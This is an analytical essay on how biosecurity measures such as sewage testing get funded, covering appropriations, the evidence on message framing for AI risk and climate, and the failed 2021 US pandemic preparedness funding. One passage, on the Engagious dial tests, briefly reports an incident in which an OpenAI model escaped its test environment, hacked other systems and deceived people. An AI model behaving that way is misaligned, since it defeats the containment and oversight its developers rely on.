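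The House committee approved its bill on party lines in June. NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis from the association of local health departments, sets the amounts beside the president's request:

| Programme | 2026 | President's request, 2027 | House bill, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sequencing (Advanced Molecular Detection) | $43m | $66m | $58m |
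| Preparedness grants to health departments | $735m | $350m | $750m |
| Grants for laboratories and outbreak tracking | $40m | $40m | $55m |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | $307m | $0 | $70m |
| BARDA | $1,050m | $654m | $1,060m |

The committee rejected a plan to cut the CDC's budget by nearly half, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Part of that cut would have come from moving programmes to a new agency. Congress often provides more or less than the president requests. For 2026, the White House requested $4.0 billion in budget authority for the CDC and Congress provided $7.7 billion. For 2024, a different president requested $10.2 billion and Congress provided $8.0 billion.

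Most programmes go through this process every year because their appropriations last only a year. If Congress misses the deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps existing lines near their previous level. A programme without a line has no funding for the stopgap to continue. The current deadline is 11 December, but Ladyzhets expects Congress to push the negotiations into January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Advocates who spent 2026 winning over Republican chairs may then have to persuade their Democratic successors.

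Britain makes more of its budget decisions in private and for several years at a time. In a spending review, the Treasury bargains with ministers and sets each department's budget. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day spending up to the spring of 2029. Parliament has to approve the money but almost never changes the amounts. Departments support large proposals with business cases that follow the Green Book, so cost-benefit analysis has a formal role in spending decisions that it lacks in Congress. A proposal that does well in this analysis may still not get funded, because it has to fit within the department's total budget.

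An advocate of sewage testing in Britain needs to persuade a health minister, the minister's officials and the Treasury team that oversees their department. It helps if the testing contributes to a target the department has already promised to meet. Once the department's budget is settled, the programme is safer from yearly politics than an American one, but officials can still move money away from it without a public vote.

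### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians may get little credit for preventing a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched the results to federal spending records and to a database of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Relief spending was mostly payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, while preparedness spending included flood control and hurricane planning.

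Healy and Malhotra then compared each county with itself over time to see whether the president's party did better after more spending there, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county. Doubling relief payments raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. They found no detectable change after more preparedness spending, even when they left out each election in turn.

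Federal spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Yet preparedness seems to have been well worth the money. When a county received 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.11% lower, after controlling for relief and earlier damage. Healy and Malhotra calculated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

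These returns are uncertain, because the standard error implies a range of roughly 0.03% to 0.19% for the fall in damage and governments don't choose sites for flood works at random. Applying the voting result to pathogen detection is also a stretch, because the study covers natural disasters and votes for president, while members of Congress write the appropriations.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters might overlook preparedness. A relief payment goes to a particular household, while a flood wall protects everyone behind it. The benefit may come after the politician has left office, and nobody can see the damage that would have happened otherwise. A co-benefit such as an early measles warning comes sooner and is easier to see, but unlike a relief payment, it doesn't give money to individual households.

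Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in *Political Behavior* in which people with medium or high exposure to disasters were no more willing to support preparedness spending than people with little exposure. The researchers attributed opposition to missing or mistaken information about what preparedness achieves compared with relief. This explanation is more encouraging than voters not caring about the future, but supporting flood walls in a survey is easier than voting for the politician who built them.

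According to NACCHO, House appropriators wrote in their report on the 2027 bill that preventive work often happens "without public notice", and they urged the CDC to publicise its successes.

### Finding a budget that already exists

In 2026 a biosecurity advocate proposed "adjacent reframing" as a way around some of these obstacles. The advocate was writing for fellow members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has taken a strong interest in pandemics. The advocate thinks members are good at finding neglected measures but bad at getting governments to adopt them, and suggests that before promoting a measure they find out who already cares about something close to it, which mainstream budget could pay for it, and which performance target the ministry actually tracks.

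The main example is metagenomic sequencing. As memories of COVID-19 fade, few politicians will fund it as a defence against rare catastrophes. The author would instead attach it to routine tracking of respiratory disease and to monitoring of antimicrobial resistance, the spread of germs that survive the drugs meant to kill them. Both already have responsible officials and annual funding. The author also recommends that pilot projects measure outcomes budget holders care about, such as staff absences and the cost of care, and that people from outside the movement make the case.

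Antimicrobial resistance is an attractive source of funding in the United States. The CDC had $197 million for it in 2026, more than four times its budget line for pathogen sequencing, and the president requested another $22 million for 2027. But the CDC wants the increase for finding particular drug-resistant germs that spread in hospitals, including the fungus *Candida auris*. A metagenomic network would have to help find these germs to get a share.

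This could take money from other health work, such as tuberculosis or measles control. The author acknowledges such trade-offs but thinks they are uncommon, because adjacent reframing usually draws on budgets not classed as global health, such as education, workplace safety, infrastructure and economic resilience. If sequencing or cleaner indoor air helps the departments that hold those budgets meet their own goals, the total funding available for biosecurity grows.

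The reply doesn't fit the main example, since antimicrobial resistance and respiratory disease both come under health budgets. It is also weaker in the United States than it sounds, because education and workplace safety share an appropriations bill with the CDC, so money for all three comes out of the same $209.9 billion. Infrastructure is a better case, because transport has a separate bill, as the breakdown in CBO's *H.R. 7148, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) shows.

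The 2027 request may contain an example of the problem. It would raise the CDC's vaccination line by $50 million, but NACCHO says the White House indicated that the increase was for Biothreat Radar. NACCHO also says it was unclear whether any of the money would go to immunisation. No existing vaccination programme would lose money this way, but anyone reading the budget would think vaccination had gained $50 million.

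The author based the proposal on watching advocates at work, not on a study of past campaigns. The proposal is a plausible account of how budgets grow, but it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

### Where the money stops

Some programmes are authorised but never funded. Congress has authorised a scheme to help repay public health workers' student loans, and NACCHO has made it a priority, but the House bill for 2027 provides no money for it. The SEWER Act's $150 million a year could also go unfunded, as much of the White House's 2021 pandemic plan did.

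Emergency money brings a different problem, because a programme can grow large before anyone has agreed to keep paying for it. The American Rescue Plan, the COVID-19 relief law of 2021, paid for most of the sewage network's growth, and the CDC planned for that money to last until 2025. By June 2026 the network had about 1,300 sites covering 144 million people. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February that the new appropriations act seemed to have averted a crisis. Four months later, Amalia Corby of ASM told The Sick Times that the network relied on "a patchwork of funding" and had no budget line of its own. Both accounts can be right, since the network was funded for the year without any commitment that the funding would continue.

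The damage is slow and uneven. Ohio told The Sick Times that it could pay for testing until July 2029, while Massachusetts and Utah had money only until July 2027. Most of the states that replied said all their testing money came from CDC grants. Ladyzhets (2026) reported in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* that the CDC had warned in late September of a gap in data from about 200 sites while it awarded a new contract.

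A measure attached to an everyday programme can lose its funding when the government cuts that programme. The president's request would end the Hospital Preparedness Program, and the House bill would cut it by more than three-quarters and end its main grants to states. A hospital that relied on those grants to plan for an engineered pandemic would lose the money even if nobody in Congress opposed such planning. The adjacent reframing proposal therefore recommends that biosecurity advocates spend some of their time defending ordinary programmes, including sewage testing, because rebuilding a network during the next pandemic would cost far more than keeping it.

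## What experiments show about persuading legislators and voters

Advocates who use adjacent reframing assume that officials will respond to whichever benefit a message puts first. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on legislators, mostly by sending them different emails and counting how many opened them or clicked a link. Others have tested messages on the public, and the longest line of that research is about climate change.

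### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two AI policy researchers at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They report the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). They sent each office one of six emails at random. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. Half the emails framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and half as a matter of ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

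Schiff and Schiff then recorded which offices clicked on the links, and which registered for or attended a webinar on AI for state legislators that December. Compared with the background-only emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two was not meaningful. The choice of frame made no difference in either party. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

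So legislators responded to having something worth reading, and it didn't much matter whether it was about competition or ethics. On this evidence, leading with the economy neither gains nor loses an advocate attention. We can't tell from the experiment how an email about extinction would have done, because a wrongful arrest and a race with China are both present-day concerns.

The percentages are also relative. If 3% of offices would have clicked anyway, a 34% increase is one more office in every hundred.

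That 3% is a realistic figure. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, sent two emails about child abuse and neglect to about 6,500 state legislators in the spring of 2021, and about 3% clicked through to the policy brief. Purtle and colleagues wanted to know whether legislators would pay more attention to a problem if they saw what it cost their own state. One group of states got local figures on how common abuse was, plus its cost to the state's schools, courts and child welfare services. A second group got the local figures without the costs, and a third got national figures without costs. An invisible image in each email recorded whether anyone in the office had opened it. For the first email, the opening rates were:

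| Content of the email | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | about 19% | 11.3% |
| National figures only | 18.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |

Compared with the national version, mentioning the economic impact raised opening rates by about nine percentage points among Democrats but had no effect among Republicans. This counts against the assumption that economic arguments are the way to reach conservatives. It also contradicts what legislators said in a 2017 survey, in which they, and Republicans especially, rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important.

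Including the costs in the email didn't raise click rates, which were the same in all three groups, and only 16 legislators asked for a consultation after the first email. Since people decide whether to open an email before they read it, Purtle and colleagues attribute the whole effect on open rates to the words "economic impact" in the subject line.

Even the effect on opening may not be real. Purtle and colleagues randomised whole states so that legislators in the same state wouldn't compare different versions, which left 50 units instead of 6,500. Legislators from the same state tend to behave alike, and once the researchers allowed for that, the odds of opening the version with costs could have been anywhere from about half to more than two and a half times the odds for the national version. The party difference comes from an analysis without this correction, so it only weakly suggests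 that economic evidence works on Democrats.

In an experiment described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer randomized whether legislators in an unnamed Southern state received information about bills, then measured whether it changed their positions. Positions are a much better outcome to measure than clicks because they are closer to an actual decision. But the experiment compared having the information with not having it, so it doesn't show which justification for a bill persuades best.

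### Does Congress follow the public?

Many advocates try to reach legislators through voters instead. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs that this works, using about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public and 1,477 from Congress between 2017 and 2019. Software sorted the tweets by whether they discussed innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries. Schiff tested whether the public's attention tended to rise before Congress's did.

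Congress followed the public's tweets about AI in general and about AI as an economic matter, but not those about the ethics of AI. Ethics came up in 28% of AI tweets by members of Congress, as often as innovation did, but in only 5% of the public's. The members probably picked up their interest in ethics elsewhere, for example from experts or campaign groups.

Schiff warns that this kind of analysis gives only suggestive evidence about causes. A news story could prompt the public to tweet on Monday and a congressional press office to tweet on Thursday, without either influencing the other. People who tweeted about AI in 2018 were also not typical of the public, and some of those who tweeted about its economic promise presumably worked in the industry.

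Congress also does not always act on what it talks about. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad statements about AI ethics often failed to become specific policy proposals, and that events and statistics pointing to ethical problems got far less attention than economic and geopolitical ones. If the same is true of state legislatures, economic arguments may have an advantage when legislators write bills, even though click rates were equal in the 2021 email experiment.

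### Jobs, children and extinction

The best-known message test on AI risk comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

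Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk came last. (The same paper draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, but that was a separate study from June 2025, and it did not test these messages.)

Two findings complicate this result. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, ahead of inequality and mental health, and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons can cause a global catastrophe, so people were not simply rejecting messages about enormous disasters. The jobs messages also had a weakness, because people in focus groups rarely connected their worries about work with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

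The test came from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, together with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper treats extinction as a real danger and expresses the hope that public anger over jobs and children will produce rules that also protect against it. But the organisations have an interest in showing that their preferred campaign would work, and they describe the results a little too strongly. The summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* calls existential risk "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

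A forced choice can also make a popular message look unpopular. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is compatible with the forced-choice result, because agreeing with a statement requires no trade-off, and someone can sincerely agree that extinction matters while finding a message about their children more compelling.

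The ranking is probably the more relevant of the two for government funding, because a subcommittee with a fixed spending ceiling also makes a forced choice. But the subcommittee has to weigh AI against other uses of the money, such as cancer research, whereas the respondents chose only between messages about AI.

A bigger problem with using this test to support co-benefit framing is that a co-benefit has to come from the same measure that reduces the risk of catastrophe. Sewage testing does find measles, but research on keeping advanced AI under control doesn't obviously save anyone's job. The test shows which harms from AI people care about most, and a government could respond to those harms with retraining grants and age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns might stall at such measures.

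### Does talk of extinction crowd out everything else?

Critics of the extinction argument often say that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If so, advocates who raised it would weaken their own case for acting on everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

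The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the existential ones.

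This is fairly good evidence that an advocate can mention extinction without making an audience care less about anything else. It is weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas and funding. People can worry about one problem without worrying less about another, but a government can't spend the same dollar on both.

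In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious looked for a way to combine the two. It played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. The scripts started with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe and what the government should do about it.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first round of tests failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. The script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and these worked better on liberals. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in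 deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had sounded like conjecture in July had become reality by August.

Engagious gives no figures for this effect. The script also changed between rounds. The second version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Without random assignment, nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the incident. But the finding is plausible, and it suggests that it is easier to persuade people about a catastrophic risk after a smaller event of the same kind. Biosecurity advocates have been able to cite COVID-19 as such an event since 2020.

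Participants in the first round supported all six policies, such as having the Department of Energy test AI systems and requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This helps the case for leaving catastrophe out of the argument for a policy, at least when the policy is already popular. However, most of the policies were restrictions on companies, and Engagious does not report asking anyone what they would pay for them.

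The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, but the institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, when many participants would barely have heard of ChatGPT. All the messages were about AI and bias, so the experiments did not test how people respond to messages about catastrophe.

### The longer record on climate

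Climate campaigners had the same idea earlier. In 2009 the scholar Nisbet, quoted in McCright (2016), wrote that repeatedly connecting climate change to what a wider range of Americans cared about, through trusted voices, could generate enough public engagement for policy action.

Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, seemed to confirm this on a very large scale. They questioned 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants imagined their country after it had acted on climate change, and judged whether various things would be better or worse. The researchers grouped the answers into four kinds of co-benefit:

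- development, such as economic growth and scientific progress
- less dysfunction, such as less pollution and disease
- benevolence, meaning a more caring and moral community
- competence, meaning more skilled and capable people

People who expected more development or benevolence were also more willing to take political action, change their habits at home, and donate. These links were about as strong as the link between believing climate change was important and being willing to act. They also held, particularly for development, among the 908 participants who doubted that climate change was real.

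Among the co-benefits, reduced pollution and disease had the weakest links with willingness to act. This is discouraging for biosecurity advocates, who mention better health more than any other co-benefit. The finding may not apply to biosecurity, though, because cleaner air is a side effect of climate policy, while disease control is the purpose of a public health agency.

A year later Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans, they randomly assigned each participant a text that justified climate policy by the dangers it would avert, its economic benefits, its benefits to the community or its health benefits. The choice of justification had no reliable effect on support for government policies, willingness to change personal behaviour or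 willingness to act as an environmentally minded citizen. Among people who didn't think climate change was serious, the justifications based on benefits may have lowered support for policy in the first experiment, but this could easily have been chance.

The two papers measured different things, which explains most of the disagreement. Bain and colleagues recorded people's existing beliefs rather than assigning them messages, and found that those who expected good things from climate action supported it more. The expected benefits may have motivated them, but it is equally possible that people who already wanted climate action assumed it would bring many benefits, as supporters of most causes do. Bain and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes, although the word "motivate" in their title implies otherwise.

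Both papers could also be right. Believing that a green economy will bring prosperity may affect how people vote, but a paragraph in a survey may be far too little to create that belief. Bernauer and McGrath lean towards this explanation. Their participants had been hearing claims and counterclaims about climate for years, and political loyalty had settled most of their opinions before they read the text.

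The results of other experiments fall between these two. Severson and Coleman found that scientific arguments, secular moral arguments and arguments from economic fairness raised support for climate policy, but arguments from economic efficiency did not. Climate Home News noted, in its coverage of Bernauer and McGrath's results, that health arguments have made people feel more hopeful about climate policy. Bernauer and McGrath describe the effects in the wider literature as weak and inconsistent, and suspect that many experiments that found no effect were never published.

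They concluded that policymakers should keep climate risk as the main justification, which goes a little further than their data. If all the justifications did equally well, an advocate could use any of them. The case for keeping climate risk depends on a separate argument that attention is scarce and governments have already invested heavily in that message. A biosecurity advocate, with no such investment, could conclude from the same result that it is fine to talk about measles.

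Combining both kinds of argument might be worse than using either one alone. Bain and colleagues cite research suggesting that messages about the importance of climate change and about co-benefits may counteract each other, at least among American conservatives. The Engagious tests suggest the opposite, but they depended on telling the story in a particular order and had no comparison group that heard only one half of it.

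### From clicks to appropriations

None of these experiments measured whether a government spent more money. The closest measure came from Bain and colleagues, who entered participants in a draw for $150 and asked how much of it they would give to an environmental group if they won. A student's promise to share a prize is very different from a senator's decision to cut one programme to pay for another. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed many lawmakers about extinction directly, but not as an experiment.

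The experiments don't cover pandemics either. The 2025 test's messages about weapons of mass destruction come closest. Nobody seems to have written to legislators about a sewage-testing programme and randomly varied whether the letter presented it as protection against measles or against an engineered virus.

Some of the climate results may understate how well framing would work for biosecurity. Bernauer and McGrath expected frames to matter more for people who know little about a subject or have no firm opinion on it, which is true of most legislators on metagenomic sequencing. It was also true of them on AI in 2021, but probably no longer is. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to study how a bipartisan subject can become partisan. If AI becomes partisan, as climate did, advocates can't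 count on each frame working equally well in both parties, as it did in the 2021 emails.

Nearly all the experiments gave people a single message and recorded their immediate reaction, without presenting an opposing argument. A real budget request takes most of a year and faces opponents who want the money for something else. Engagious did test an opposing script that promised health, longevity and growth, and participants mostly disbelieved it, though an AI company's own lobbyists might be more persuasive.

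A good experiment on funding would be hard to run. The House and Senate subcommittees that fund the CDC have only a few dozen members in total, far too few for a randomised trial. There are more counties, and some could decide for themselves whether to pay for sewage testing. Suppose 10% would agree after a letter about engineered pandemics and 13% after a letter about measles. A researcher would need about 3,600 counties to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the United States has only about 3,100.

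## Pandemic preparedness sold as jobs and public health, 2021 to 2026

No experiment has tested whether an argument for funding leads to an appropriation, but the 2021 fight over pandemic money comes close. The Biden administration asked for tens of billions of dollars to prepare for the next pandemic and based much of its case on jobs and everyday health. The timing was very favorable, since COVID-19 was still killing Americans and Democrats held the presidency and, narrowly, both chambers of Congress, but Congress never provided the money.

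### From $30 billion to zero

In March 2021 the White House published the American Jobs Plan, which proposed about $2 trillion of spending on roads, power lines, home care, research and much else. A section about manufacturers and small businesses included $30 billion over four years "to create U.S. jobs and prevent the severe job losses caused by pandemics". The money would restock the national stockpile of medical supplies, take prototype vaccines through early human trials, speed up work on tests and treatments, and bring the manufacture of drug ingredients back to the United States.

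Jobs from testing prototype vaccines are harder for a senator to point to than jobs at a new drug factory, and the White House didn't estimate how many jobs the testing would create. The paragraph that mentioned jobs also warned that catastrophic biological threats were becoming more likely, partly because pathogens were easier to make and modify. Politicians usually practise co-benefit framing this way, putting the everyday benefit first and the catastrophe further down.

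By September the plan had grown and the pitch had moved towards health. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, announced a programme costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. He warned that another serious pandemic, possibly worse than COVID-19, might come within a decade, and promised that the new tools, such as a home test cheap enough to take every day, would be "valuable for everyday public health and medical care". But he said the government would have to deal separately with wider problems in American public health, such as a weak workforce and poor data systems.

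The administration wanted at least $15 billion of the total immediately, through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The rest would come from later appropriations. The House at first agreed, and its draft of the Build Back Better bill that month contained $15.8 billion for pandemic preparedness. But Democrats needed the vote of Senator Joe Manchin, who objected to the bill's cost. Negotiators cut the bill from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, and the preparedness money fell to $3 billion. Manchin rejected that version too. A much smaller bill became law in August 2022 as the Inflation Reduction Act, with no money for pandemic preparedness.

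Accounts of this episode give several different totals, mainly because they cover different periods or define preparedness differently:

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $30bn | March 2021 | The American Jobs Plan request, over four years |
| $65.3bn | September 2021 | The full White House plan, over seven to ten years |
| $15bn | September 2021 | The minimum first payment on that plan |
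| $51.8bn | September 2021 | The first House draft, general public health included |
| $19.2bn | Autumn 2021 | The revised draft, general public health included |
| About $10bn | Autumn 2021 | The revised draft, counting preparedness and grants to health departments and the CDC |
| $3bn | Autumn 2021 | The revised draft, preparedness only |
| $88.2bn | March 2022 | The next White House request, over five years |

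The $10 billion figure comes from The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, which added $7 billion for health departments and the CDC to the $3 billion. Journalists also described the September request as half the original, which is true of the first payment. The full September plan was more than twice as large as the March request but lasted longer, so the yearly amounts were similar, at $7.5 billion in March and between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion in September.

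### A larger request and a law without much money

The administration responded to its defeat by asking for more money. Its 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness, or about $17.6 billion a year, as mandatory funding, which would not have needed a new appropriation each year. The largest share, $40 billion, was for developing and manufacturing vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. Another $28 billion was for the CDC, $12.1 billion for medical research, $6.5 billion for work abroad and $1.6 billion for drug regulators.

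The largest item in Shulman and Thornley's package is a pandemic preparedness request, extended to ten years at $176.4 billion. Their calculation may well show that the money would be worth spending, but Congress had already turned the request down.

The foreign part of the request did no better. It included $4.5 billion to start a World Bank fund to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. The White House appealed to self-interest, saying that a biological threat anywhere can become an emergency everywhere. When the Pandemic Fund opened in November 2022, pledges from all donors came to about $1.4 billion, less than a third of what the administration had sought from Congress alone.

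Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 as part of that year's main spending law. The act created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy and made the director of the CDC subject to Senate confirmation. It did far more to reorganise the government's preparations than to fund them. In the Brookings Institution's *Building Resilience* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, called the act a good first step whose biggest problem was funding. A Senate committee under Peters had investigated the response to COVID-19 and made 17 recommendations. Six or seven were under way by April 2025, but none was complete.

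### Which part of the bill shrank most

The best evidence on what legislators protect comes from the two drafts of Build Back Better. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, gives the totals for the bill's public health provisions:

| | First draft | Revised draft | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public health | $36bn | $16.2bn | 55% |
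| Pandemic preparedness | $15.8bn | $3bn | 81% |
| Whole bill | $3.5tn | $1.75tn | 50% |

Funding for general public health shrank by only a slightly larger percentage than the bill as a whole, but preparedness funding shrank by much more. If negotiators had also cut preparedness by 55%, it would have kept about $7.1 billion instead of $3 billion.

The line items suggest why. Less than half of the $16.2 billion was for health departments and the CDC. Most of the rest would have trained doctors and nurses or paid for buildings, including $3.4 billion for medical residencies at community clinics and $2 billion for construction at health centres. The total also included $90 million for palliative and hospice care, mostly to train staff. Nearly all of these items had recipients who knew who their senators were and what they stood to lose. Every state health department would also have received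 a share of $3.5 billion in grants under a formula based on population and social need.

Of the $3 billion for preparedness, $1.4 billion would have gone to laboratories at the CDC and in the states, and $300 million to the Food and Drug Administration. The remaining $1.3 billion would have been split among vaccine factories, the stockpile, drug supply chains, laboratory safety and BARDA, the emergency vaccine and drug office. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The Hill that this shortchanged the development of vaccines against whole families of viruses. That work would probably matter more than the other items in a pandemic caused by an unfamiliar virus.

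The everyday part of the bill shrank less than the part aimed at pandemics, which shrank the most even though the White House had also promoted it for its benefits to jobs and public health. This suggests that an everyday benefit helps protect funding when particular people will receive it, but helps much less when it is only a way of describing the programme.

One bill can't prove this, because the two parts differed in many ways besides their everyday benefits. The White House had already said that most of its plan would depend on later appropriations, so negotiators could tell themselves that they were postponing preparedness rather than abandoning it. KFF's categories also overlap. Health departments could have spent their $7 billion on disease surveillance and emergency planning, among other things, so an analyst could reasonably count that money as preparedness. In the end, the Inflation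 Reduction Act left out both parts.

### Why Congress dropped it

Competition inside the bill is the best-documented explanation. In September 2021 the journalist Lee Harris reported in *The American Prospect* that preparedness had become an early target for cuts. Twenty Democrats, organised by Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, had asked congressional leaders for the full $30 billion. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, did not sign. He had supported preparedness in 2005, citing the 1918 influenza pandemic to argue that Americans would forgive spending on preparations that turned out to be unnecessary. But in 2021 he was also trying to add dental, hearing and vision care to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. AARP, the large lobby for older Americans, would complain if Democrats dropped those benefits, but no comparable group would complain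 about cuts to prototype vaccines.

Selling preparedness on everyday benefits such as jobs may even have made the competition for funding harder, because it set preparedness against programmes that exist to provide those benefits. The American Jobs Plan also included $115 billion for roads and bridges and $400 billion for home care. A senator who mainly wanted jobs had better ways to get them, and one who mainly wanted better public health could fund health departments directly.

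Some on-the-record evidence supports the claim that constituents weren't asking for the money. Harris found no existing constituency for pandemic prevention, and Torres told The Hill that it had less organised advocacy behind it than other issues and was not as "sexy" as climate change. A more specific account is second-hand. A participant in a 2022 online discussion said that a former senior official, who had been one of the White House's main links to Congress, had told them the administration couldn't fight effectively for the money because representatives' constituents weren't demanding it.

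The same participant recalled hearing that Democratic leaders had asked members for their top three priorities, to find out what they could cut without a backlash, and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness. The participant heard this in a conference talk by Gabe Bankman-Fried, who ran a group lobbying for the money, and admitted to paraphrasing from memory. Both accounts fit what happened, but the first comes from an unnamed official with a reason to blame somebody else, and the second passed through at least two people before anyone wrote it down.

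Torres also suggested that Congress had "amnesia" about the worst of COVID-19. That is an odd explanation for what Congress did in the autumn of 2021, when the disease was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Fatigue is more plausible, since people living through one pandemic may not want to think about another, but nobody seems to have measured fatigue among legislators.

The evidence that the White House applied only weak pressure is circumstantial. The administration halved its own immediate request before the House had published a draft, and it did not answer when The Hill asked whether the reduced sum was adequate. In September, Lander had told reporters that discussions with Congress were going well and that he was very optimistic. The White House may have pushed hard in private and lost, or it may have already decided to use its influence on something else.

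These explanations mostly complement each other. Low demand from voters would have mattered less without the bill's spending ceiling, and the ceiling would have mattered less if the White House had insisted on keeping the item. They show that the everyday arguments were not enough, even during a pandemic, to protect an item with no organised group behind it, but they don't show that those arguments did harm.

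### The lobby that tried to stay quiet

Gabe Bankman-Fried ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that campaigned for pandemic preparedness. Its money came largely from his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One of its goals was a vaccine within 100 days of the discovery of a new pathogen. The group bought two rounds of advertising that each cost at least $100,000, supported sympathetic candidates in both parties, and hired lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists 13 lobbyists, all former government staff, including past aides to the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Jerry Moran. They lobbied on the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, and the yearly health appropriations.

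This strategy differed from co-benefit framing but also aimed to avoid a fight about values. Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris it was an advantage that people had not yet made pandemic preparedness part of their political identity, because the issue would stall in Congress if it became partisan. He thought it was better to make disease control a dull budget line before the next outbreak forced people to choose between their health and their freedom. Some of the specialists Harris interviewed also thought $30 billion could pass unnoticed in a $3.5 trillion bill.

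Harris saw the weakness in this at the time, because a small item without popular support is also the easiest to cut when a bill has to shrink. In the autumn the group was still asking for an extra $2.5 billion for BARDA. Sean McElwee of Data for Progress, a think tank working with the group, pointed out that this was not much in a $1.75 trillion bill, but that argument is weak if every other group with a small item can make it too.

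The group also tried to bypass legislators through ballot measures. In Denver, it supported a 2021 measure to fund pandemic research with a higher marijuana tax, which voters rejected. In California, it backed a much larger initiative to tax incomes above $5 million and spend the money on detecting and preventing pandemics. This would have given the work its own source of revenue, so it would not have had to compete for appropriations every year. The initiative never reached a vote. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the group lost its main source of money.

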